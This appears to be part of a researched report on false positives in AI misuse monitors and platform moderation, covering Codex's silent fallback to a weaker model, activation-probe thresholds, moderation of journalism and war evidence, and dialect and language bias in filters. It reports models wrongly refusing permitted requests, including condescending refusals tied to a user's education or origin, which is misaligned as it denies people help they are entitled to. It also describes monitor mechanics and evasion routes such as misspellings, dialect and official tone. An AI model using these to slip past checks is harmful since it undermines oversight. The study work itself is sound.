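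Daniel Vaughan, who writes a blog about Codex, gives the most detailed description of the process in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). He writes that if the classifier detects signs of suspicious activity, the request goes to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker hacking skills. After repeated flags, every request from the account can go to that model until the user passes verification or the restriction ends.

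*Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) lists legitimate tasks that have set off warnings, including checking how a program stores its passwords and keys, assessing a publicly known vulnerability in a component the program uses, and writing a fuzz harness, which feeds a program malformed input to see whether it crashes. The first two are ordinary maintenance. There is more reason to flag fuzzing, because programmers use it to find their own bugs but attackers use it to find bugs they can exploit.

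A software update can also suddenly make things worse. Vaughan (2026) describes a July incident in which problems with version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line tool led to an emergency rollback within four days. By then, flagged requests could drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.2. Vaughan's posts help identify the kinds of task affected, but they don't contain a sample for estimating a rate.

A paying Codex customer wrote on the forum Hacker News, in *Ask HN* (2026), that the tool had become slower and felt different one afternoon in February. The customer turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. This is the user's own account, and the log extract shows which model answered but not why. The cause could have been a classifier's decision or a software fault.

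A silent switch is harder to challenge than a refusal, because a programmer who doesn't know about it may blame the prompt or the code and has no reason to report an error. Anthropic faced this objection over a separate Fable 5 safeguard that limited help with developing advanced AI models. After criticism from AI researchers, it told Fortune that it would make that safeguard visible to users. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that false positives might increase while it refined its classifiers.

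### Measuring false alerts in long coding sessions

Coding agents make monitoring harder because a session can last for hours. After one instruction, the model may read dozens of files, run commands, examine the results and revise its work. The monitor has to check all of it, and one false flag can interrupt the job.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). Their probe produces a new harm score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. To evaluate it, they divided each conversation into passages, such as one request or one action by the model, and took the highest score in each.

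A conversation gets a flag if any passage scores too high:

$$\max_{c}\,\bigl(s_c - b_{\text{role}(c)}\bigr) \ge \delta$$

Here *s<sub>c</sub>* is the highest score in passage *c*, and *b* is a reference level, which differs between the user's requests and the model's own work. The team chose δ so that the probe flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a set reserved for calibration. They also tried a stricter target of 1%.

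Long sessions are riskier for innocent users because the maximum in the formula can rise but can't fall as a session goes on, so hours of harmless work don't offset a single high score. In the team's main test, the probe flagged 0.80% of the passages in wholly harmless conversations, but it flagged at least one passage in 5.44% of those conversations.

The team then kept the thresholds fixed and tried the probe on other harmless material.

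| Harmless material | Number tested | Flagged at the 1% setting | Flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the main test | 3,454 | 0.98% | 5.44% |
| Real coding sessions | 3,217 | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Single security requests | 750 | 2.00% | 5.73% |

At the 5% setting, the probe flagged about 43 of the 750 security requests and about 18 of the 3,217 coding sessions, some of which ran to around a million tokens. The probe was about ten times as likely to flag a single harmless security request as an entire session of ordinary programming.

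The security requests came from a test for false refusals, which probably includes questions that sound more alarming than the average analyst's, so working analysts could be flagged less often. But the probe also flagged 9.64% of harmless conversations from one supplier of single-question cybersecurity data, almost twice the 5% target.

Penetration testers may fare worse than any of these figures suggest. To label passages for the main test, Alfano and colleagues had a language model answer a series of questions about the policy. If uncertain answers led to different verdicts, they left the passage unlabeled and excluded it from the evaluation. Requests whose harmfulness depends on a contract the model can't see are among the most likely to be excluded.

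The measurements don't show precisely how the risk grows with length, because the team sorted the coding sessions into six bands by length and each band contains very few of the roughly 18 flagged sessions. The design of the probe clearly mattered, since another type, calibrated to the same 5% target, flagged 1.62% of the coding sessions, or about 52. A target met on calibration data is therefore a poor guide to how often programmers will be flagged.

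Language models that read the text wrongly flagged less harmless material than the probe did. Each of the three models tested flagged at most three of the coding sessions and between 2.27% and 3.33% of the security requests at the 5% setting. In the same test, they caught 74.8% to 76.7% of harmful requests, while the probe caught 78.7%. The comparison on coding sessions is uneven because the language models judged each session as a whole, while the probe could raise an alert at any token. Running a language model at every step would also be slow and expensive.

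A developer can combine a probe and a language model in a two-stage check like OpenAI's. Anthropic does this for Fable 5.1, with the probe as the first stage, so a false alert from the probe may delay a programmer only briefly. Anthropic still needs to watch long sessions closely, because longer tasks by AI agents are what make widespread abuse possible. It weighted its classifiers' training data towards these tasks for that reason. Exempting programmers who leave an agent running all afternoon would also exempt the attackers Anthropic most wants to catch.

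## Journalists, archivists and people who study extremism

A penetration tester can show a contract proving that the target company consented to the attack, but a reporter investigating a militant group has no such consent and usually no document proving that the work is legitimate. The evidence is more likely to be in the text itself. Reporters attribute the statements they quote, archivists label videos with a date and place, and researchers classify the recruitment posts they collect. A monitor that reacts mainly to subject matter may give these texts much the same score as the militants' own.

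### Using words and mentioning them

A news report can quote a call to violence in full without calling for violence. Philosophers describe this as the difference between using an expression and mentioning it. Someone who says "The bridge is unsafe" uses the words to make a claim about the bridge, while someone who says "The engineer wrote 'the bridge is unsafe'" mentions them and claims only that the engineer wrote them.

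Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether language models can distinguish using a hateful or false statement from mentioning it to oppose it. They paired such statements with replies that opposed them, for example a reply rejecting the claim that a vaccine is "gene therapy". The best model they tested, GPT-4, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When the team asked it to judge whether each reply was itself hateful or misinformation, it misclassified about 9% and 10%, respectively.

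GPT-4 seemed more likely to make errors when replies to misinformation contained quotation marks, the usual sign that someone is mentioning words. It misclassified 25% of the replies with quotation marks and 10% of those without. Few replies had them, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but Gligorić and colleagues had expected a gap because people tend to quote the most severe language word for word. A reporter who quotes exactly, as editors require, could be more likely to be wrongly flagged than one who paraphrases.

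The errors also depended on the subject. GPT-4 classed 12% of the replies to antisemitism as hate speech, compared with 1% of the replies to hatred of women. A monitor like this could wrongly flag a researcher who studies antisemitism more often than one who uses the same methods to study hatred of women.

The team fixed much of the problem by explaining the distinction to GPT-4, giving it examples and telling it to reason step by step. It then misclassified only 1.6% of the replies to hate speech, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell from 80% to 78%. GPT-4 is long out of date, so newer models may make far fewer of these mistakes even without the extra instructions. But Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can disguise harmful speech as quotation.

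Distinguishing quotation from endorsement helps a monitor only when the harm would come from endorsing the words. Suppose a reporter pastes in a militant group's recruitment speech and asks for a translation. The speech is propaganda, but she isn't recruiting anyone, and the translation would give an attacker little help. If she pastes in the group's bomb-making manual instead, she is still only quoting it, but the translation would be just as useful to someone building a bomb. A monitor might therefore have reason to block the request even if it correctly identified her purpose.

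### Missing evidence of war crimes

Social media companies have dealt with this problem for years, partly because people who commit war crimes sometimes film and publish them. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based largely on seven videos of killings, some of which his own unit had posted. A platform that removes such a video may be applying its rules correctly, but investigators lose evidence. In *Video Unavailable*, Human Rights Watch accepts that platforms should quickly remove content that incites violence, but asks them to preserve what they remove for investigators.

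In April 2020, the organisation checked how much of the Facebook, Twitter and YouTube content cited in its reports since 2007 had disappeared. It also obtained figures from Mnemonic, a non-profit that archives material from the conflicts in Syria and Yemen.

| Collection | Items | No longer available online | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content cited by Human Rights Watch | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
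| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |

These shares include posts that users deleted or made private themselves, and posts that broke the platforms' rules, so none of them is a false-positive rate. The error messages Human Rights Watch got generally didn't explain why an item was unavailable.

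The figures also leave out anything that disappeared before an archivist could save it. In the first three months of 2020, automated systems flagged 93% of the videos that YouTube removed, and YouTube took down about half of those before anyone watched them. Most of the videos had nothing to do with war, and the largest category was spam and scams. But if YouTube removed a witness's video of an airstrike that quickly, no archive would have recorded it as missing.

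Outsiders can find out little about why a video was removed. In 2019 Nick Waters, an investigator at the journalism organisation Bellingcat, found an unusually clear YouTube video of an airstrike in Yemen that Amnesty International concluded had killed at least 55 civilians. The video had been online for several years, but the day after Waters sent the link to a colleague, who watched it, it was gone. He wondered whether their viewing had triggered an algorithm. An acquaintance who asked YouTube for him told him only that the removal was "certainly not completely random". Waters later learned that Mnemonic had a copy.

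Some platforms also block known terrorist videos by matching their digital fingerprints against a shared database. An exact copy has the same fingerprint whether a recruiter or an archivist uploads it. Cutting the video or adding context changes the fingerprint, so a reporter's annotated version and a recruiter's edited one both get past the filter. The embeddings that AI companies use to cluster requests are much less sensitive to small changes. This makes them harder to evade, but a few sentences of a reporter's commentary may not move a request out of the militants' cluster.

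### Meta's enforcement in Arabic and Hebrew

It's impossible to tell from missing videos whether a platform treats one group of speakers worse than another. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, commissioned the consultancy BSR to examine this after fighting broke out between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. BSR interviewed staff and affected users, reviewed individual cases and had access to internal data.

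BSR found that, relative to the number of speakers, Meta had wrongly removed more content in Arabic than in Hebrew. Meta also seemed to miss more rule-breaking posts in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Another was its rule on dangerous organisations, which draws on US government lists of terrorist groups. BSR says these lists focus disproportionately on Muslim individuals and organisations. Hamas is on the lists and governed Gaza, so a local reporter could hardly cover politics there without naming a banned group.

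BSR couldn't reliably measure the gap because nobody had established how many posts in each language broke the rules, so the right removal rates were unknown. BSR found no evidence that Meta or its staff had intended to discriminate.

In one case, a worker at a Meta contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and mistakenly added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Posts with that hashtag then disappeared from search results. People had been using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers a few days earlier.

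A wrong removal could also add a strike to the user's record, and strikes made an account's posts harder to find. Users who didn't appeal kept the strikes. BSR considered this especially serious for journalists and activists, who were trying to reach people during a crisis.

The closest parallel to suspicion by cluster comes from WhatsApp. Meta correctly acted against groups belonging to terrorist organisations, but unintentionally disabled the accounts of some journalists and academics. BSR doesn't explain how this happened, but the most likely explanation is that they had joined the groups to follow what was happening. WhatsApp can't normally read users' encrypted messages, so it probably acted on group membership and not on anything the journalists wrote. It restored the accounts after learning of the mistake. Joining a group is deliberate, so it is stronger evidence of a connection than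 asking a question similar to a stranger's, but it still led to bans on innocent people.

In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) reports that it has carried out 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations, including sending Arabic posts to moderators who are likely to know the dialect. It stopped work on giving users more specific reasons for strikes, citing other priorities, although it says it already gives specific reasons in most cases. A journalist who doesn't get a specific reason has to guess which part of a report caused the strike.

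### When naming a banned group counts as praise

Meta used to treat the Arabic word *shaheed* as praise of terrorism whenever it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals. The word is often translated as "martyr", but people also use it for victims of war, accidents and natural disasters, and it is a common name in some communities. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and can overturn them, examines the rule in *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*.

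Meta told the Board that *shaheed* probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The company normally allows posts that report on, condemn or neutrally discuss dangerous people, but it didn't apply those exceptions to this word. The Board gives the example of a resident who complains about the state of a road named after a listed person. Under the rule, Meta would remove the complaint if it included the honorific in the road's name.

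Many of these removals were deliberate. Meta knew the rule caught harmless posts, but a fixed rule was easier to apply to an enormous number of posts than a judgement about context. The Board thought the rule might also discourage news organisations from covering listed groups at all, since they could lose their pages after repeated violations. A count of removed posts would not include the articles they decided not to share.

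The Board commissioned an analysis of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Only two supported Hamas. The sample included only posts that were still online, and Meta might already have removed others that supported Hamas, so the result doesn't show that the rule was unnecessary. CyberWell's *Shaheed* covers 300 posts containing the word, all of which CyberWell, an organisation that had warned the Board about terrorist propaganda, had first flagged as highly likely to be antisemitic. That sample was therefore skewed towards harmful posts. Neither sample can show what share of the posts that Meta removed was harmless. That would require a random sample of the removed posts, which only Meta could provide.

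Meta agreed in 2024 to end the blanket ban. According to the Oversight Board, the company had acknowledged that the word was one of the most over-enforced on its platforms. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports that the Board later found a 19.5% rise in the number of daily posts that contained the word and got more than 50,000 views. The new rule may not explain all of the increase, since wars in the news could also have contributed.

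Human review doesn't necessarily help when the instructions are at fault. In January 2022 a large Urdu-language newspaper in India posted on Facebook that the Taliban had announced the reopening of girls' schools. According to the Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), a classifier sent the post to an Urdu-speaking reviewer, who removed it as praise of a terrorist organisation. When the newspaper appealed, a second Urdu-speaking reviewer agreed. The post then entered a queue for correcting likely mistakes, but Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers assigned to it and none of them got to the post. Meta restored the post only after the Board took up the case.

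Meta couldn't explain why both reviewers were wrong, and it didn't require them to record their reasons. But it preferred reviewers not to infer a user's intent, and its policy was to remove posts whose intent was unclear. A newspaper's name on the page is good evidence that a post is news, but the instructions discouraged reviewers from concluding this unless the post made it explicit.

A harder case came from Syria in November 2024, as the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham led an offensive against the government. A Facebook user who identified as a journalist posted a video of one of the group's commanders urging fighters to attack. The caption named the commander but added no commentary. Meta removed the video within 15 minutes, after almost 5,000 views. In the Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025), the members agree that the post broke Meta's rules, but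 a majority wanted it restored because civilians needed information about a fast-moving war. The minority replied that the speech was an order to kill and contained little that would help civilians stay safe. A more accurate reading of the post would not have settled this disagreement, because both sides understood what it said.

Meta has continued to make simpler mistakes. The Oversight Board's *Washington Post article on Israel-Palestine* (2024) describes how Meta removed a user's post for linking to that newspaper's chronology of the conflict. In *Press Release By The Oromo Liberation Front* (2026), Meta admits that it wrongly removed two posts about an Ethiopian political party getting its head office back. Meta restored all three posts after the Board contacted it.

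Wrongful removals depend on how certain a system must be before it acts, as well as on the rules it enforces. After the October 2023 attacks, Meta lowered the confidence it required to remove posts automatically. Jewish Insider's *Meta to end ban of word ‘shaheed’ after year-long review* (2024) reports that Meta was reacting to a surge in violent content, and that Meta's Oversight Board found the change had removed posts that should have stayed up. The change came when witnesses and reporters had the most to document.

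### Error figures from 2025 and 2026

Individual cases show how mistakes happen but not how often. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users take disputes with platforms to independent bodies, which has produced more systematic evidence. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, describes its decisions from April 2025 to March 2026 in its *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Type of decision | Cases reviewed with the content | Share overturned |
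|---|---|---|
| All removals of posts | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Removals under rules on dangerous organisations and individuals | 36 | 61% |
| Account suspensions | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Decisions to leave a reported post online | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The 36 cases are the most relevant to people who report on terrorism, but they are too few to show whether the rule leads to more errors than others. Users also choose which decisions to dispute, and those who believe they were wronged are more likely to do so, so these cases don't show that 61% of all such removals are wrong.

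Platforms often don't give Appeals Centre Europe the material it needs. In about two-thirds of its decisions on removed posts, the centre never received the content and ruled for the user by default. The table excludes those rulings. The problem was worse for suspensions, where the centre could review fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes that users submitted.

The last row of the table shows that the centre disagreed with most of the decisions to leave reported posts online, including 70% of those about hate speech. Platforms were missing harmful posts as well as removing harmless ones, which complicates any argument for simply removing less.

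The figures from platforms' own appeals are much larger. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports a European Commission estimate that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions users contested. Again, these are only the decisions that users chose to contest, and they cover every kind of rule.

Meta loosened its moderation in January 2025 and later announced that mistaken removals had fallen by half. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that total removals also fell, by as much as 50%. If both halved, fewer people lost harmless posts, but each removal was as likely to be a mistake as before. That would suggest Meta was removing less without getting better at distinguishing reporting on extremism from praise for it.

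### What investigative reporters can expect from an AI service

AI companies make similar decisions about requests the public never sees. Suppose a reporter is investigating a ransomware gang that has published a hospital's patient records. She begins by asking Claude Fable 5 to summarise the gang's earlier attacks. Anthropic classes news and high-level descriptions of cyber activity as benign, so its cybersecurity classifiers should allow her request.

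Next she wants to know which servers host the stolen files, who is behind the gang leader's nickname, and what members have written on dark-web forums. These questions fall under open-source intelligence, which Anthropic describes as "identifying systems, networks, or people." Anthropic includes dark-web research under this heading. It classes open-source intelligence as low-risk dual use, a category it still blocks a large fraction of. The reporter is therefore more likely to get a fallback when she tries to find something new than when she asks about what others have published.

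If she wants a program to copy the gang's website page by page, the cybersecurity classifiers aren't meant to respond, because Anthropic puts web scraping outside their scope. Anthropic says separate classifiers block some out-of-scope activities, but it doesn't specify whether scraping is one of them.

There are good reasons to be cautious about identifying people. A stalker might ask the same questions to find a former partner, and the gang might ask them to find the informant who spoke to the reporter. Unlike a penetration tester's client, the people a reporter investigates usually haven't consented and may have strong reasons to object. Social media rules have a similar conflict. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* records its view that Meta should make an exception to its privacy rules in a case about news coverage that showed the passport details of a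 Russian activist, who had torn up the passport at a press event.

Anthropic's list describes what the company intended in July 2026, so it can't show how many reporters the classifiers have blocked. In September, Anthropic said it now flags some work less often, mainly programming and defensive security, so investigators who search public sources may have benefited less.

The list also covers only cybersecurity. People who study extremism are more at risk from monitors that group or count requests. A researcher who asks for help classifying several hundred recruitment posts, or a content moderator who asks for a translation of each one, ends up with an account full of extremist material. Clio's summaries leave out names, so they could omit the university or employer that would explain the requests.

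### Which findings apply to AI services

A post can do harm when other people see it, so a platform can examine the post and its likely audience. A request to an AI model does harm only if the user does something with the answer, which can make a reporter's request less risky than a post. Facebook had reason to worry about spreading the Syrian commander's speech to thousands of people, but a private translation for one journalist doesn't spread it. A request involving the bomb-making manual is harder to justify because the answer itself could be dangerous, and a platform's exception for news reporting would be a poor model for the AI company's rule.

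The removal and reversal rates shouldn't be applied to AI services, because they depend on each platform's rules, how many posts break those rules and who appeals. The kinds of mistakes platforms made are a better guide. Meta removed posts when the user's intention was unclear, and Fable 5's safety margin blocks cybersecurity requests unless they look very clearly safe. Both policies put the burden on people whose purpose is unclear. The WhatsApp bans are also relevant to any AI company that acts against everyone connected with a suspicious group. The blocked #AlAqsa hashtag is less relevant, because a language model that reads a whole conversation is much less likely than a word list to confuse a mosque with an armed group.

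Outsiders will find it harder to discover such mistakes in AI services. Human Rights Watch could check its old links, and Mnemonic could compare its copies with what remained online, but nobody outside the company can check private conversations this way. A blocked reporter can publish her own conversation, but it may contain unpublished findings or identify a source. Even an appeal could require her to tell the company more about an investigation than she wants to.

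An AI company could commission a confidential review, as Meta did. The reviewers would need a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, judged by people who understand journalism and extremism research. BSR had access to Meta's internal data but lacked such judgements for the posts as a whole, so it could identify the direction of the errors but not their rate.

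## Non-native speakers and speakers of dialects

Researchers who study wording can write the same request in two ways, which avoids the difficulty BSR had with Arabic and Hebrew posts. If a filter allows a harmless request in standard American English but blocks it in Singaporean English, the subject can't be the reason.

Such comparisons have found that some filters wrongly flag more harmless requests when the writer uses a dialect, while others miss more harmful ones. Most of the tests cover filters for violent, sexual or hateful content, or a model's own refusals, so the monitors that AI companies use against biological and cyber misuse may behave differently.

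### How wording could move someone towards a flag

Suppose a pharmacist in Nigeria, whose first language is Igbo, asks a chatbot in imperfect English which pesticides are most dangerous to children. The topic of her question already makes her an adjacent user, and her wording could make her look more suspicious in several ways.

The strongest evidence is for mistakes in training labels. A classifier learns from texts that people or models have labelled as harmful or harmless. If the labellers mistake a dialect for hostility, the classifier learns the same mistake. Researchers showed this for hate speech in 2019, but not for requests about poisons or hacking.

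Embeddings can reflect how people write as well as what they write about. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, measured this for harmless requests to an image generator. The average similarity between a request in standard American English and its African American English version was 0.69, where 1 means identical embeddings. For Chicano English, a variety spoken in Mexican American communities, it was 0.61. Two different standard English requests from the same category scored 0.56, so changing the dialect moved the embedding almost as far as changing the request.

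These embeddings came from CLIP, a model that matches text to images, and a misuse monitor may use embeddings that are less sensitive to style. This is conjecture, but a monitor like Brown and colleagues', which embeds the conversation itself, might group the pharmacist partly with people who write like her if its embeddings are at least as sensitive to style as CLIP's.

Unusual spelling can also look like obfuscation, since attackers misspell words to get them past filters. In tests by Kim and colleagues, random misspellings made one filter flag more harmless requests but had almost no such effect on another.

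A non-native speaker who gets a refusal may blame her English, reword the question and try again, as someone probing the safeguards would. She may also need more attempts when nothing is blocked, because models can give worse answers to less fluent English prompts. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) found this pattern across 34 models. Non-native speakers may therefore lose access over repeated flags more often than native speakers, but this is conjecture because the available tests examine single prompts, not a series of attempts.

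### Hate-speech labels and AI-text detectors

In 2019 Thomas Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech or abuse. All of them predicted abuse substantially more often in tweets written in African American English. The same year, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers could be up to twice as likely to call such tweets offensive. To test a remedy, they told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in. The annotators were then less likely to label it offensive, which suggests that some of the original labels were misreadings.

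Developers now often train classifiers on text that language models have written and labelled. This avoids human annotators' mistakes but can introduce the models' mistakes. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research finding that reward models, which grade another model's answers during its training, were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English.

AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a machine wrote something, can mistake non-native speakers' writing for a machine's. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed about 61% of these essays to AI, but they rarely did so with essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people with a smaller vocabulary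 tend to write more predictably. When the team had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the error rate fell to about 12%.

A later test shows that this bias isn't inevitable. In 2024 Yang Jiang and colleagues built detectors using a large sample of essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate, and the team found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. But the detectors were trained on the same kind of essay they were tested on, so the result doesn't show that the commercial tools Liang and colleagues tested are unbiased.

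Misuse monitors screen for harm rather than machine-written text, so neither error rate applies to them. The older finding would matter more if a company treated formulaic English as a sign that an account was automated.

### Five dialects in image-generation filters

The most detailed recent evidence on dialect comes from Kim and colleagues' August 2026 audit of image generators. They started with 2,400 harmless prompts adapted from photo captions and 2,216 harmful ones. GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in five varieties of English, and the team ran all the versions through three text filters. Two of them, NSFW-T and LatentGuard, are research tools that anyone can download, and the third is OpenAI's moderation service.

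In one example, a user asks for a black-and-white photo of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. NSFW-T scored the request 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. Its threshold is 0.5, so it blocked only the second version.

| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmless prompts flagged by LatentGuard | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|---|
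| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 25.4% |

No variety of English had the most wrong flags from every monitor. Speakers of Chicano English had by far the most from NSFW-T but fewer than standard English speakers from LatentGuard. The reverse was true for speakers of Jamaican English. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged at most 0.25% of the harmless prompts in any variety, but it also missed most of the harmful ones.

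Kim and colleagues then tested whether the filters were reacting to dialect or to any unfamiliar text. They added random misspellings to the standard prompts until the embeddings had shifted as much as they did for each dialect. NSFW-T's rate of wrong flags hardly changed, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain its response to Chicano English.

The team's own figures show that misspellings raised LatentGuard's rate of wrong flags from 3.8% to between about 6% and 9%, roughly as much as the dialects that affected it most. The team concludes that misspellings have a negligible effect in general, but the effect on LatentGuard does not seem negligible. LatentGuard could therefore be more likely to wrongly flag a non-native speaker who spells badly, even one who doesn't use a dialect.

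No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts. As a partial check, the team had another model translate the prompts back into standard English, and their meaning and toxicity scores barely changed. Real speakers may use fewer or different dialect features than the prompts do, so the table is better evidence that a filter can react to dialect than of how often it would block people from a particular community.

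A safeguard can also change the picture without blocking the request. PromptGuard adds a safety instruction to the text before the image generator uses it. When harmless requests were in standard English, the picture made with PromptGuard matched the request markedly less well than the picture made without it about 20% of the time. For the five dialects, this happened 40% to 50% of the time. The rate was 40% even for Indian English, which the text filters handled about as well as standard English. Some of the poorer matches may reflect a different layout or style rather than censorship. But a user who gets the wrong picture without a warning has no reason to suspect a safeguard.

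To find the cause, Kim and colleagues retrained the model behind NSFW-T with different mixtures of English. When every training example was in standard English, the retrained filter's accuracy averaged 95% but was 68% for the worst-affected group of prompts. Its rates of wrong flags for the dialects differed from its rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the examples were in the five dialects, the average difference fell to about 0.1 points.

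That remedy would take little work, but the test was probably too easy. The harmless and harmful prompts came from different collections, and the retrained filters could tell them apart almost perfectly, which is rare with real requests. Every dialect example also came from the same model, so a filter could learn to recognize that model's imitation of a dialect without getting better at classifying what real speakers write.

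### When users state who they are

Haq and Saldías compared how chatbots respond when users state their identity and when they write in a dialect. They gave two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. Some prompts began with a statement that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others left this out but gave the instruction in standard American English, African American English or Singlish, a colloquial Singaporean variety.

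Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white, and 1.8 points less likely when he said he was Singaporean. Prompts in dialect, which didn't mention identity, had much lower refusal rates. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak" and conclude that users do better by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it.

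The raw counts suggest a simpler explanation for African American English. Gemma seems to have refused fewer of these prompts mostly because they didn't state the user's identity. Only 38 of its 1,743 refusals were outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which may have been ordinary confusion about an unfinished sentence. Gemma evaded 630 prompts from users who said they were Black, compared with 116 in African American English and 95 in standard English with no stated identity. The dialect therefore didn't reduce evasions compared with standard English.

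Singlish did better than plain standard English, with only 16 evasions. But each dialect was represented by a single sentence of instructions, so the result may depend on that sentence. We can also learn little from it about the pharmacist, because Gemma's behavior isn't evidence of how a separate monitor would score her question.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies, which varied in education and English fluency, before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a foreign user with little education and limited English, and 3.6% without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused slightly less often with that biography than without one.

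Some of Claude's refusals reflected condescension rather than suspicion of the user. It told one user that the terminology seemed to be outside the experience of someone from a small village. Other refusals depended on the topic. Claude refused to answer questions about nuclear power, weapons, drugs and anatomy for less educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered the same questions for other people. These models are long out of date, and few people begin a chat with their biography. But several chatbots now store facts about their users, and a company's automated checks may read those facts too, as Anthropic's do for Fable 5.

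Other tests confirm that the effect depends on the model. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that when a prompt included the persona of a Black person, some models never wrongly refused, while others wrongly refused 40% of the time. Llama models wrongly refused about 41% of prompts with the persona of a white person, compared with 6% for Gemma 2. Merely mentioning a group can be enough to cause a refusal. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama 3 refused to respond to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity."

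### Languages other than English

If the pharmacist wrote in Igbo instead, a filter might be less likely to flag her. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (April 2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard filters on 669,280 requests for articles containing false claims in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*. They used the same requests in eight languages, filling in names and places from 195 countries. Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% of the requests in English but only 9.1% in Igbo. Rates in the other languages ranged from 31.9% in Farsi to 50.3% in Urdu.

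Every request in this test was harmful, so the results don't give a false-positive rate. Llama Guard 3 may be better at recognising misinformation in Urdu, or it may be more likely to flag anything in Urdu. Only a test with harmless Urdu requests could show which. The figures are also low partly because some of the false claims, such as one about falling employment, didn't clearly fit any of the Meta categories that the filter enforces.

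*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured false positives using questions based on AI regulations in 13 language settings. On the simplest questions, 11 existing filters wrongly flagged between 0% and 46% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged 0%, but it caught only about 1% of the harmful questions. The filter gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94% of the harmful questions and wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless ones. These rates combine all the languages, so they can't show whether Arabic speakers get more wrong flags than German speakers.

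The same test suggests that a professional tone affects filters. Zhao and colleagues also wrote more complex questions in the style of technical reports and official correspondence. Ten of the 11 filters wrongly flagged fewer of the harmless questions in this set, and ten also caught fewer of the harmful ones. The questions differed in content as well as tone, so tone may not fully explain the results. If tone does matter, filters are less likely to flag people who can write in an official style, whether or not they are honest.

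Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 0.42% of their harmless prompts in standard German and 0.21% in standard Arabic, about the same as in English. The rates for Bavarian and Egyptian Arabic were similarly low. But the share of harmful prompts the service caught fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic.

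Measurements of models' own refusals vary more. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports refusal rates for harmless prompts in South Asian languages. One small Mistral model refused 61.6% of the prompts in Punjabi, Qwen and Llama models refused around 22% to 33% in most of the languages, and GPT-4o and Grok 3 refused least. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers asked models to remove the hate from hateful posts, the models wrongly refused much more often in Spanish than in Chinese. Post length didn't explain the difference.

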